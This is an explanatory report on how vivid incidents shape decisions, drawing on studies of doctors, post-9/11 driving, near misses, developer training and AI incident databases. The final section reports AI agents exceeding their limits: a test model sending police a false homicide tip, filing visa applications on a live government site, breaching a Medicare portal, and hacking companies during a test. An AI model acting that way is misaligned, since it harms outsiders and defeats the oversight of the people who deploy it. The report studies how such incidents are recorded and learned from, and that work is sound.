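A vivid incident is most likely to mislead people when they already have good figures on a risk, because one more case then adds little to what they know. The best evidence comes from doctors, whose decisions researchers can compare before and after something goes wrong with a patient. Most of the doctors' reactions were small and soon faded, though one was large and lasted most of a year. The doctors were mainly reacting to their own cases, whereas staff at an AI company more often hear about a failure than live through one, and there is less evidence on the effect of hearing about one.

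### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes by slowing clotting, but it sometimes causes serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) note that only 30% to 60% of suitable patients take the drug, and that the usual explanation is that doctors overestimate the danger of bleeding.

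The researchers used Ontario health records to find 530 doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while on warfarin, and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the three months before and after. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients treated before the bleed with the first treated after it. Of the patients treated before the bleed, 48.5% received warfarin, compared with 41.9% of those treated after. More than nine in ten of these patients were at high risk of a stroke.

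They also found 704 doctors who had a patient with atrial fibrillation suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. These doctors did not clearly prescribe more warfarin afterward, though one might have expected them to. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.60 means that a doctor who had given warfarin to 48 in every 100 patients now gave it to about 36.

| Days since the event | After a bleed on warfarin (95% confidence interval) | After a stroke without warfarin (95% confidence interval) |
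|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91 to 180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181 to 270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
| 271 to 360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

The drop after a bleed was larger from the fourth month on than in the first three, perhaps because some doctors took a while to find out about it. The same doctors' prescribing of ACE inhibitors, a heart and blood pressure drug, did not change. That makes it less likely that they had become wary of drugs in general or had begun to see healthier patients.

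The result for strokes is less firm. The study could reliably detect only a rise of about 30% or more in the odds of prescribing, and by the end of the year the estimated odds were 23% higher, so doctors may have slowly started to prescribe a little more. But from the fourth to the ninth month the intervals for bleeds and strokes do not overlap, so doctors do seem to have reacted differently to the two.

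Choudhry and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the availability heuristic. A bleed that puts a patient in hospital is dramatic and easy to remember, but a stroke is just as dramatic, so memory alone can't explain the difference. The other is what the physician Alvan Feinstein called the chagrin factor, doctors' tendency to avoid the choices they would most regret. They may regret harm they caused more than harm they failed to prevent.

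Harm from acting is also easier to tell as a story than harm from not acting. When a patient bleeds on warfarin, a doctor acted and the patient suffered for it, which is close to what Freeman and colleagues require of a story. When a patient who never took warfarin has a stroke, it looks like the disease taking its course. To make that a story about prescribing, someone has to describe a treatment that never happened. A collection of true stories will therefore overrepresent harm from acting.

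If a company gives an AI agent too much access and the agent deletes a database, the press may cover it, but nobody is likely to write about a dull upgrade the company put off, even if the delay loses a little data every week.

### Reactions to the last patient

Manasvini Singh, a health economist, studied 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors over 21 years at two hospitals. According to a press release from UMass Amherst, her university, doctors tended to switch delivery methods after a complication. If a doctor's last patient had complications in a vaginal delivery, the doctor was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby by caesarean. After a complicated caesarean, the doctor was 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. The ranges reflect different statistical models.

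In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh estimates that these effects may have led to up to about 23 caesareans and 50 vaginal births a year at each hospital that were wrong for the patient. The number of switches is small, but Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on the study, report a slightly higher chance that the mother or baby died when a doctor had switched after complications.

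Li and Colby also report that only the most recent delivery influenced the doctors, and that complications two, three or four patients earlier had no effect. The tendency to switch was slightly stronger when the two deliveries were within 20 hours of each other, and it disappeared when they were more than 72 hours apart.

Doctors reacted to a bad vaginal birth as well as to a bad caesarean, although a vaginal birth often results when the doctor does not intervene. So the warfarin result probably depends on more than whether the doctor acted. An obstetrician sees the complication within hours and knows which decision preceded it. A stroke may come months after a doctor decided against warfarin, and a different doctor may treat it.

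A colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, can find cancer early but occasionally causes bleeding or a tear. Keating, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy*, studied 30,704 American doctors, mostly in primary care, of whom 4,864 had at least one patient go into hospital or die after such a complication. These doctors decide whether to recommend colonoscopies but do not perform them. The number of colonoscopies among a doctor's other patients fell by 2.1% in the second quarter after the complication, then returned to normal.

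The fall came in the second quarter, probably because patients wait months between a recommendation and the examination. It was tiny. The average doctor in the study had about ten older patients a year who got a colonoscopy, or two or three a quarter, so a 2.1% fall is one fewer colonoscopy that quarter for about every 20 doctors who had a bad case. Breast cancer screening, which Keating and colleagues used as a check, did not change.

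The fourth study concerns a diagnosis rather than a treatment that went wrong. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill and is easy to miss because many illnesses cause shortness of breath. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors tested 9.0% of these patients for a clot. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed a clot, that doctor's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or one extra test for about every 70 patients. Ly found no significant change over the next 50 days.

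Fear of a lawsuit probably does not explain the extra tests, because patients cannot sue these doctors for malpractice in civil court. Doctors also did not test more after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the increase depended on which illness they had just seen.

Experience did not reliably protect doctors from overreacting. In the colonoscopy study, only the younger doctors changed their practice, but Li and Colby report that in the delivery rooms the more experienced doctors switched methods more often.

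### Hearing about it from somebody else

All these doctors had treated, or at least been responsible for, the patient who had the complication. Keating and colleagues also checked whether a complication affected other doctors in the same practice, and found no detectable change. Perhaps the doctors did not discuss their bad cases, or hearing about a colleague's patient was too weak an experience to change a recommendation. The effect on the doctors directly involved was only 2.1%, so a smaller effect among their colleagues would also have been hard to detect.

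An earlier study by Ly suggests the opposite. In an interview published as *Perception of Malpractice Risk is Contagious Among Colleagues* (2019), he says that after someone reported an injury against a doctor in Florida, the doctor's colleagues ordered about a third more scans. The increase was larger if the patient had died, but it was temporary.

Second-hand news can change what practitioners do, at least when it suggests a risk to them. A doctor who hears that a patient has made a claim against a colleague learns something about her own chances of facing one, so the extra scans may have protected the doctors more than the patients.

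Doctors who are themselves accused of malpractice can overreact in how they treat all their patients. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021), in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, found that emergency doctors in Florida spent 5% more per patient after an allegation, whether the accuser won money or dropped the case. Spending rose for all kinds of conditions, not only the kind that had led to the complaint. If the doctors had been learning from the case, we would expect them to change mainly how they treated similar patients.

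None of these studies tested a story told to teach. The closest evidence comes from the trial of patients' accounts. The accounts changed the lessons junior doctors said they would act on, but the researchers did not report whether the doctors acted on them.

### Roads after 11 September 2001

The public's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a well-known example of people reacting to an event that most of them saw only on the news. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people especially fear dread risks, which are unlikely events that kill many people at once. Americans flew less after the attacks. If some of them drove instead, road deaths should have risen, because driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance.

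*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) used figures for the last three months of 2001 to test whether road deaths rose because people drove instead of flying after the attacks. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, 353 more people died in car crashes than the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000. That is more than the 266 people who died on the four planes. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year.

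The size of the effect depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without the attacks. An average of earlier years ignores the weather, the economy and any trend in road safety. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for trends, weather, road conditions and other factors, and estimated 344 extra deaths a month in late 2001, roughly three times Gigerenzer's first figure. They attributed about 2,170 driving deaths to the attacks in total. Both estimates are careful and suggest that the attacks increased road deaths, but neither is precise. About 42,000 Americans died on the roads in 2001, so even the larger estimate is an increase of only about 10% in monthly deaths, and the smaller is about 3%.

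A comment subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* also asks whether Gigerenzer committed that fallacy by drawing a conclusion about individuals from national totals. National figures can show that people flew less and that more people died on the roads, but not that those who died would otherwise have flown. The victims might have been local drivers who never took planes, in which case something else was making the roads more dangerous.

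*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) compared regional changes in driving and road deaths after the September 11 attacks. Deaths rose most where driving had risen most, as the theory predicts, though regional totals can't show for certain what individual drivers did. Living near New York, where people were most distressed, explained part of the increase in driving, but the opportunity to drive explained more. Fear may have made people want to avoid planes, but it led them to drive more mainly where driving was an easy alternative.

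After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that fatal road accidents did not rise. Avoiding a frightening risk therefore does harm only if people turn to something more dangerous. A company that bans AI agents from its databases after a deletion should ask what its engineers will do instead. The ban could cause more losses than it prevents if they type the same commands by hand late at night, but it does little harm if they simply do without a tool they didn't need.

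### Lucky escapes

Near misses can mislead people in the opposite direction. In one experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, NASA staff, space contractors and business students assessed a fictional manager who had skipped some checks on an unmanned spacecraft to save time. One group read that the mission went well. Another read that a design flaw had caused a problem, but that the craft could still send back its data because it happened to be at a lucky angle to the sun. A third read that the angle was unlucky and the mission failed.

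Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure, even though the manager had made the same decisions in every version. They seem to have treated the near miss as a success.

In another experiment, from 2008, Dillon and Tinsley had participants control a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive when the forecast warned of a dust storm that could wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. But the researchers had told participants how likely a storm was to cause a failure, so past luck was no reason to take the risk. If the odds had been unknown, surviving earlier storms could have been evidence of safety.

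With Matthew Cronin, they later found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. In scenarios about hurricanes, people who read that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms were less inclined to protect it. When the description made clear how close the harm had come, people were less reassured. These decisions about houses and spacecraft were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own property.

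An engineer who stops an agent from wiping a database may conclude that the safeguards work, or she may notice that she caught it only because she happened to be looking at the screen. If she thinks the safeguards work, she probably won't report the incident, and her colleagues will learn about the danger only when an agent tries the same thing while nobody is watching.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers can show the harm from misplaced attention. A company faces two hazards. Hazard A is rare and dramatic, such as an agent deleting a customer's whole database. Hazard B is common and dull, such as agents corrupting single records. The company measures the harm from both in the same units, and each month an engineer spends on either hazard removes 5% of that hazard's yearly harm.

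| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses a year | 2 | 400 |
| Size of each loss | 50 units | 1 unit |
| Harm a year | 100 units | 400 units |
| Harm that one engineer-month removes | 5 units | 20 units |
| Effect of moving ten months from B to A | 50 units saved | 200 units lost |

After a shocking case of hazard A, the company moves ten engineer-months from B to A. This prevents 50 units of harm from A but allows 200 more from B, a net increase of 150. The company's managers may never notice, because they will see one database deletion a year instead of two, while the 200 extra corrupted records are spread among customers who may not complain.

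The move would break even only if hazard A caused 400 units of harm a year, which means eight deletions instead of two. If deletions happen at random and average two a year, about a third of years will have three or more, so a third deletion should barely change the company's estimate, however shocking it was.

The first of two assumptions that favour hazard B is that every month of work is equally useful. Suppose instead that each month removes 5% of the hazard's remaining harm, and that the company had planned to spend 20 months on B and none on A. Moving ten of those months to A would then prevent about 40 units of harm from A but allow about 96 more from B. The move is still a mistake, but a smaller one. After about 27 months of work on B, the next month would do more good on A. So a company that has long concentrated on common failures may be right to switch, whether or not a shocking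 case has occurred.

The second assumption is that one loss of 50 units is as bad as 50 losses of one unit. This may not hold, because a customer who loses everything may go bankrupt, while one who loses a single record can type it in again. If the managers think a deletion is more than four times as bad as 50 one-unit losses, the move is correct. But it would have been correct for the same reason before the shocking case.

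### When the past figures are wrong

The example works because the company knows how often each hazard occurs. When a risk has produced few or no cases, past figures can be as misleading as a vivid story, and a vivid event may rightly draw attention to a risk that had been neglected.

Suppose the same company also faces hazard C, which would cause 5,000 units of harm if it happened. C does not appear in the company's five years of records, so a manager who relied on them would spend nothing on it. But if C happened once every 12.5 years on average, it would cause 400 units of harm a year, as much as B. There would still be a two-in-three chance of seeing no case in five years, so its absence from the records gives little reassurance.

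Then C happens once. One case in five years suggests an average of 1,000 units a year, which would make C the company's worst hazard. The estimate is very rough, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one event in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. Still, the managers would be right to move some engineers to C at once rather than dismiss the case as an anecdote.

AI companies face many risks that have no reliable base rate. Their systems change within months, so last year's failure rate may describe a product that no longer exists, and records of AI incidents leave out some failures. Putting a base rate beside a story is one way to correct the bias a vivid incident creates, but only when a reliable rate exists.

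The studies of doctors leave the same question open. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests for lung clots were unnecessary or whether the doctors had been testing too little before. If they had been testing too little, the recent case improved their decisions for ten days, and a longer effect would have been better. Singh makes a similar point about doctors who order more tests after missing a diagnosis. She is more critical of switching delivery methods after a complication in childbirth, because there is no evidence that switching prevents the next one.

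The warfarin case is clearer because trials had already measured the drug's benefit and doctors were already prescribing too little of it. A doctor could learn almost nothing new about the drug from one more bleed, but she might have learned something about her own clinic. Patients on warfarin need regular blood tests to keep the dose right, and a bleed could be the first sign that nobody was checking the results. In that case, the sensible response would be to fix the checks and keep prescribing.

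## Do software and AI developers respond to accounts of past failures?

Developers seem to think somewhat more about safety just after reading about a past failure. No published study appears to show that they then build or run software differently. The relevant experiments are small, and most asked people what they would do. The only one that recorded what people did tested training against fraudulent emails and left out IT staff.

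### A code of ethics and a remembered scandal

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, wants its members to use its code of ethics when making decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions, using 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

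Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. In each of 11 situations, everyone then chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the situations came from questions that developers had posted online.

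The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or for professionals. That was still true when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or kept the company's description open for at least 30 seconds.

The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the study tested the effect of adding a written code to that general message. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it was likely to detect a difference only if the code changed the answers of about 27% of people.

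One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal known as Dieselgate, in which software in diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. Participants had to say whether they would write software that evades a test. At the end of the questionnaire they could name any news stories they had recognised, and 19 students and one professional mentioned Dieselgate.

None of those 19 students would have written the software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students (27%) and 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) would have. If remembering the scandal were unrelated to the answer, a gap as large as the one between the two groups of students would arise by chance about once in 80 tries.

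McNamara and colleagues suggest that pointing out parallels with infamous cases might influence developers where a code of ethics does not. But students were not randomly assigned to learn about the Volkswagen scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. The researchers also asked about news stories after the students had made their decisions, so those who had refused to cheat may have been readier to mention a scandal that justified the refusal. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, so the researchers could not make the same comparison for professionals.

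Another scenario in the same experiment shows that people can choose carefully without remembering a case. It was based on a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken home. Nobody recognised the dispute, but 59 of the 63 students said they would stay late at work rather than take data home.

*Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (2022) compares failure stories with guidance more directly. Engineering students in the experiment made design decisions for internet-connected devices using either accounts of failures or design guidelines. The stories worked as well as the guidelines in helping students reason about how critical a decision was. The stories also helped students think through safety implications, while the guidelines constrained their thinking, perhaps because people who have a list tend to stop thinking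 when they reach the end of it.

Among the studies of software, that result is the most favourable to the use of stories, but it is one of the weakest. The groups were small and differed at the start, and the experiment recorded what students intended to do rather than what they did.

### Phishing training from an expert or a colleague

A phishing email impersonates somebody the reader trusts to steal a password or install harmful software. For *Who Provides Phishing Training?*, Wash and Cooper sent four simulated phishing emails to each of 1,945 staff at Michigan State University over six weeks in 2016. The study included secretaries, groundskeepers and medical workers, but excluded faculty and anyone in an IT department.

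The first time people clicked on a link, they saw a randomly chosen page. Some pages contained facts and advice about phishing, and others contained a short story by a victim. Each page listed either "Dr. Rick Wash, a computer security expert" or a fellow employee as its source. A control group saw a page with no training. Of the 502 people who clicked at least once, 421 did so early enough for the researchers to see whether they would click on a link in a later email.

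| Source of the training | Clicked again after advice | Clicked again after a story |
|---|---|---|
| Security expert | 18% (14 of 76) | 34% (30 of 88) |
| Fellow employee | 25% (22 of 87) | 24% (21 of 89) |

In the control group, 23% clicked again (19 of 81).

The effect of reading a story rather than advice depended on the source, which statisticians call an interaction. When the source was an expert, people who read the story were 16 percentage points more likely to click again than people who read the advice. When the source was a fellow employee, they were about 2 points less likely. With the two sources combined, 29% of people who read the story and 22% of people who read the advice clicked again, and a reader who saw only these figures would wrongly conclude that stories do somewhat worse whoever tells them.

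Wash and Cooper offer two explanations. People may take advice more seriously from experts and stories more seriously from peers, or experts may have a strong influence, for better or worse, while peers have little. The results fit the second explanation slightly better, because neither page from a fellow employee did better than no training.

It is harder to explain why an expert's story would do harm. The researchers compare it to signs in an American national park that were meant to discourage theft but led to more of it by making stealing look common. The wording may also have mattered, since the story is a first-person confession that includes the line "Stupid me, I should have known that it was a trick." Coming from a security expert, those words could have seemed odd, or suggested that anybody would fall for such an email. The harm is also consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding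 that people who argue from stories seem less competent.

The differences may also be due to chance. If the five pages had all been equally effective, differences this large would still arise about one time in five. The interaction is about 17 points, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives a plausible range from about -1 to 36. Wash and Cooper still believe the effect is real, and they recommend that security teams keep giving advice and make clear that it comes from experts.

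A separate group of 51 online workers judged that the story and the advice taught the six most relevant lessons equally well. But the experiment still compared one story with one page of advice, the design that O'Keefe and Hoeken criticise.

If the pattern is real, an AI company's security team should probably not send out incident reports written as confessions under its own name. The experiment did not test a senior engineer describing her own mistake. She would be both an expert and a colleague, the kind of storyteller that junior doctors in Bath asked for.

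### Reading AI incidents in class

Research on teaching with AI incidents is at an early stage. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes one 80-minute class in a graduate course on AI and society. Each student looked through ten entries from a different part of the database and picked one that caught their attention. They recorded who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. In teams of four, they then found a recent incident that was missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

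The researchers gave students a questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it. Thirty students completed both. Two thirds said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest said they had been highly motivated already.

The students also named the value they thought AI developers most urgently needed to address. After the class, more chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the mix of cases caused the change, because the database holds many accidents involving self-driving cars, and in most entries the people responsible faced no serious consequences.

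Students may have ranked the risks of AI partly by what a catalogue happened to contain. That would have improved their rankings if safety failures are the more urgent problem, but distorted them if such failures are only easier for journalists to notice. An unfair hiring system may harm thousands of people without producing a single event to report. The instructions may have added to the problem by asking students to pick whatever caught their eye.

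Students with different backgrounds also drew different lessons. Of the ten who had studied AI ethics before, five chose accountability after the class, compared with one of the 20 who had not. These numbers are small, and no control group spent the 80 minutes on something else. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, so students may have wanted to please them.

There has been little follow-up. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a review of how researchers have used incident databases, cites the class as its example of work on awareness. Kong (2026), in *From Incident to Insight*, describes a similar 75-minute class at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which groups identified the stage of an AI project where a failure began. Kong's impression as the teacher was that many students first saw the failures as purely technical and later blamed weak oversight or poor handling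 of data, but the paper presents no student data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

### Incident news beside the prompt

The closest thing to a study of staff at a leading AI company comes from Google. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool that shows people news of AI failures while they write prompts (instructions) for a language model. They tested it on 42 Google employees, including 21 software engineers, nine product managers and four AI researchers.

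Farsight converts the user's prompt and more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the prompt is to each report. A symbol on the screen shows how many reports are related and becomes more alarming as the number rises. Clicking it opens a panel with up to 30 headlines, above a list of possible uses and harms that a language model generated.

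The symbol looks like a measure of risk, but it is based on a count of news reports. In 2023 the database held about five reports for every incident, so one widely covered failure could add several to the count. The count also doesn't reflect how often people use similar prompts without any trouble.

In the experiment, participants first worked without help to list the harms an email summariser might cause. They then used one of three aids to think about software that detects abusive text. One group had the full version of Farsight, which adds a diagram that users can extend with their own ideas. Another had a simpler version with only the symbol and the panel. The third had a document that combined existing guidance on anticipating harm. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

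People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and people who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The number barely changed in the group with the guidance document. Seven raters judged the extra harms to be about as likely and as severe, on average, as those people had thought of before, but the raters hardly agreed with one another, so their ratings are weak evidence about quality.

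The incident reports may have contributed nothing to the improvement, because both versions of the tool also displayed harms generated by a language model, and no version showed only these reports. Participants rated the news panel lower than the tool's other features. Some said the articles had little to do with their prompt, and others did not want to spend time reading them.

Participants also differed in whether they could apply a report to their own case. When they worked on the abusive-text detector, the panel often showed a report about bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some saw at once that their detector could be biased in the same way, but others passed over it.

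A few participants found the experience upsetting. One felt anxious after learning about misuse they could do little to prevent. Another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", so worrying about these harms might displace more useful work. Farsight did not suggest remedies at the time. In Los Angeles, letters about overdose deaths worked better when they included a specific plan, and incident reports might also work better with one.

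Wang and colleagues gave participants the final task immediately after they used the tool, so the improvement may not have lasted. They also did not check whether anyone later changed a real product. One participant said that, after seeing the harms, they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing.

### Concern and practice among AI developers

A story that raises concern helps only if lack of concern is the problem. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build products on existing AI models. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of failure, counting some under more than one type.

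| Concern | Average importance to developers (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to adapt a model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 4.55 | 2% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable models | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Developers gave the lowest score to irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on software to choose whom to lay off, although it features in almost a third of the incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention, but the evidence for this is modest. All the scores fall between 4.2 and 4.6, so developers consider everything important. The database also records what the public can see, so bad training data may appear there only as the biased output it causes.

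The interviews give better evidence of a gap between concern and practice. Only three of the 18 developers described examining the data behind a model for safety problems, and five described checking what was known about the model itself. Some tests were also limited; one developer, for example, picked a few questions at random and checked whether the model answered them safely.

Survey respondents said they followed most of the recommended practices fairly often. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), the average was 3.25 for ensuring the quality of data and 2.86 for collecting users' reports of safety problems. About 13% said they never collected such reports. Nobody checked these answers, and people may overstate how careful they are.

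When asked what made safety work difficult, 83% of respondents agreed that they lacked people to do it, and 79% agreed that safety policies were hard to interpret. Poor documentation of models and data was also one of the two highest-rated obstacles. Another story about a failure would not solve these problems. England's intensive care units were in a similar position when the Matching Michigan program began, since many staff already accepted that infections were preventable.

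Employers' rules made a visible difference in some cases. One interviewee's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while another's small team had only a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

Concern was less common among the intended users of Google's Farsight. Before building it, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms when writing them, but none of the other six did. One engineer admitted to not using compliance checklists "unless I have to". A well-chosen story might still alert people like these to a risk they had never considered.

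The two groups are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and interviewed 13 of them along with five people they already knew. Developers who agree to an hour-long interview may be more conscientious than most. The survey also named specific dangers, which makes it easy to agree that each is important.

Developers can also fail to learn from their own failures. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, found that engineers had no regular process for recording and reusing lessons. One engineer explained, "We study the problem in order to fix the problem", not to gain knowledge from it. Lessons depended on individual memory and disappeared when people left, and similar failures recurred. The engineers knew about these failures first-hand, so better storytelling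 alone would probably not have been enough to prevent repeats.

### What the studies measured

No study appears to have measured what staff at a leading AI company do after hearing about an incident. Some of the experiments described above come closer to this than others.

| Experiment | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | 63 students and 105 professional developers | Choices in imagined situations |
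| Failure stories or design guidelines | A small group of engineering students | Intended design decisions and the reasons for them |
| Phishing training | University staff outside IT, 421 analysed | Clicks on later emails |
| AI incidents in class | 30 graduate students with both questionnaires | Motivation and priorities |
| Farsight | 42 Google employees | Number of harms listed straight afterwards |

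The phishing experiment measured behaviour, the fifth rung of the ladder, because the university could send the emails and count the clicks itself. AI companies could similarly measure their own engineers' behaviour, because their systems may already record which agents can delete live data and when somebody last changed that access. Suppose 200 teams run such agents and half of them receive an account of the Replit deletion. If 30 of those 100 teams restrict their agents' access within a month, and 10 of the other 100 do too, the account probably led about 20 teams to restrict access. Outside researchers generally cannot see those records, so they have had to rely on questionnaires and short sessions with volunteers.

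## Which AI incidents are recorded and shared, and which are not?

Outsiders mostly learn about AI incidents that affected someone outside the company or that the company chose to disclose. They rarely learn about failures whose effects stayed inside the company, and almost never about near misses. The reporting laws in force in December 2026 change this only a little, because they cover a few very serious kinds of event and require companies to report to officials, not to other developers.

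### From the event to a developer elsewhere

In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained about the delay. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load.

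Developers at other companies could therefore read about the tip some three months after it happened. For one of them to learn of it, Anthropic had to notice it, write it down, report it to somebody outside and publish it, and then the developer had to read about it. An incident can be lost at any of these five steps.

Many incidents go unrecorded because nobody notices them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Other harms, such as those from an unfair hiring system, may not be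 obvious enough for anyone to report.

An engineer who notices a failure may fix it and move on, as the engineers at the space research centre did. Companies keep user complaints and bug reports, which Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, calls "incident analogues". But a bug report describes what to repair and may leave out who was harmed, or nearly harmed, so someone searching the company's records for incidents could easily miss it.

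Companies can also be slow to tell the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

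Even a published account may not help developers. News articles usually describe what happened to the victim, but seldom what access the agent had or which safeguard failed. Developers may also skip them, like the testers of Farsight who didn't want to spend time on its news articles.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 incidents happen in a year and each of five filters lets through half of what reaches it. About 31 incidents would reach a developer elsewhere. A law requiring companies to report every incident they had written down would double that to about 62, still less than a tenth of the total.

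Dramatic incidents that involve outsiders are also more likely to be recorded and shared than routine faults that an engineer could fix before they hurt anyone. People outside the company see a false tip to the police, for example, but they do not see an agent delete a colleague's test files.

### The public collections

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because AI companies, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, did not systematically record their failures. Anyone can submit a report, and the database's editors decide what to include. The database defines an incident broadly, as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system.

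The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news media for reports of AI-related harm. It counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, and classes events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. The definition used by a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, requires that an event "becomes public".

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and by type of risk, using seven broad domains and 24 narrower ones. This makes the cases easier to search, but the tracker adds no new ones, so a chart of its categories shows only the incidents that the database contained.

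All these collections depend heavily on the press. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured incident 1,697, about a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. He had reportedly used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. A named culprit, identifiable victims and a guilty plea made the case easy to report. The officer misused a system that worked as designed, so an engineer looking for lessons about faulty agents would need to look at other incidents.

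Newspapers also prefer new kinds of failure. They would report the first coding agent to delete a live database but probably not the fiftieth, so entries in incident databases about a type of failure could become rarer while the failure becomes more common.

Companies could correct some of this by contributing what they know, but few do. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They report that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and conclude that such databases are a good start but often lack the information people need to learn from an incident.

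### Why the collections give no base rates

The number of entries in a collection depends on how much people use a kind of system, how often it fails, and what share of the failures the collection catches, but readers see only the total. Suppose a collection lists 40 cases of agents deleting data in one year and 80 in the next. If people used three times as many agents and the collection caught the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same but journalists lost interest, so that the collection caught only half its earlier share, the failure rate quadrupled.

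Outsiders cannot calculate a base rate for AI incidents because they know neither the share that gets reported nor the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Analysts can calculate one for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. From 910 reports, analysts can infer that there were about 1,000 collisions, then divide by the number of flights, which the authorities know.

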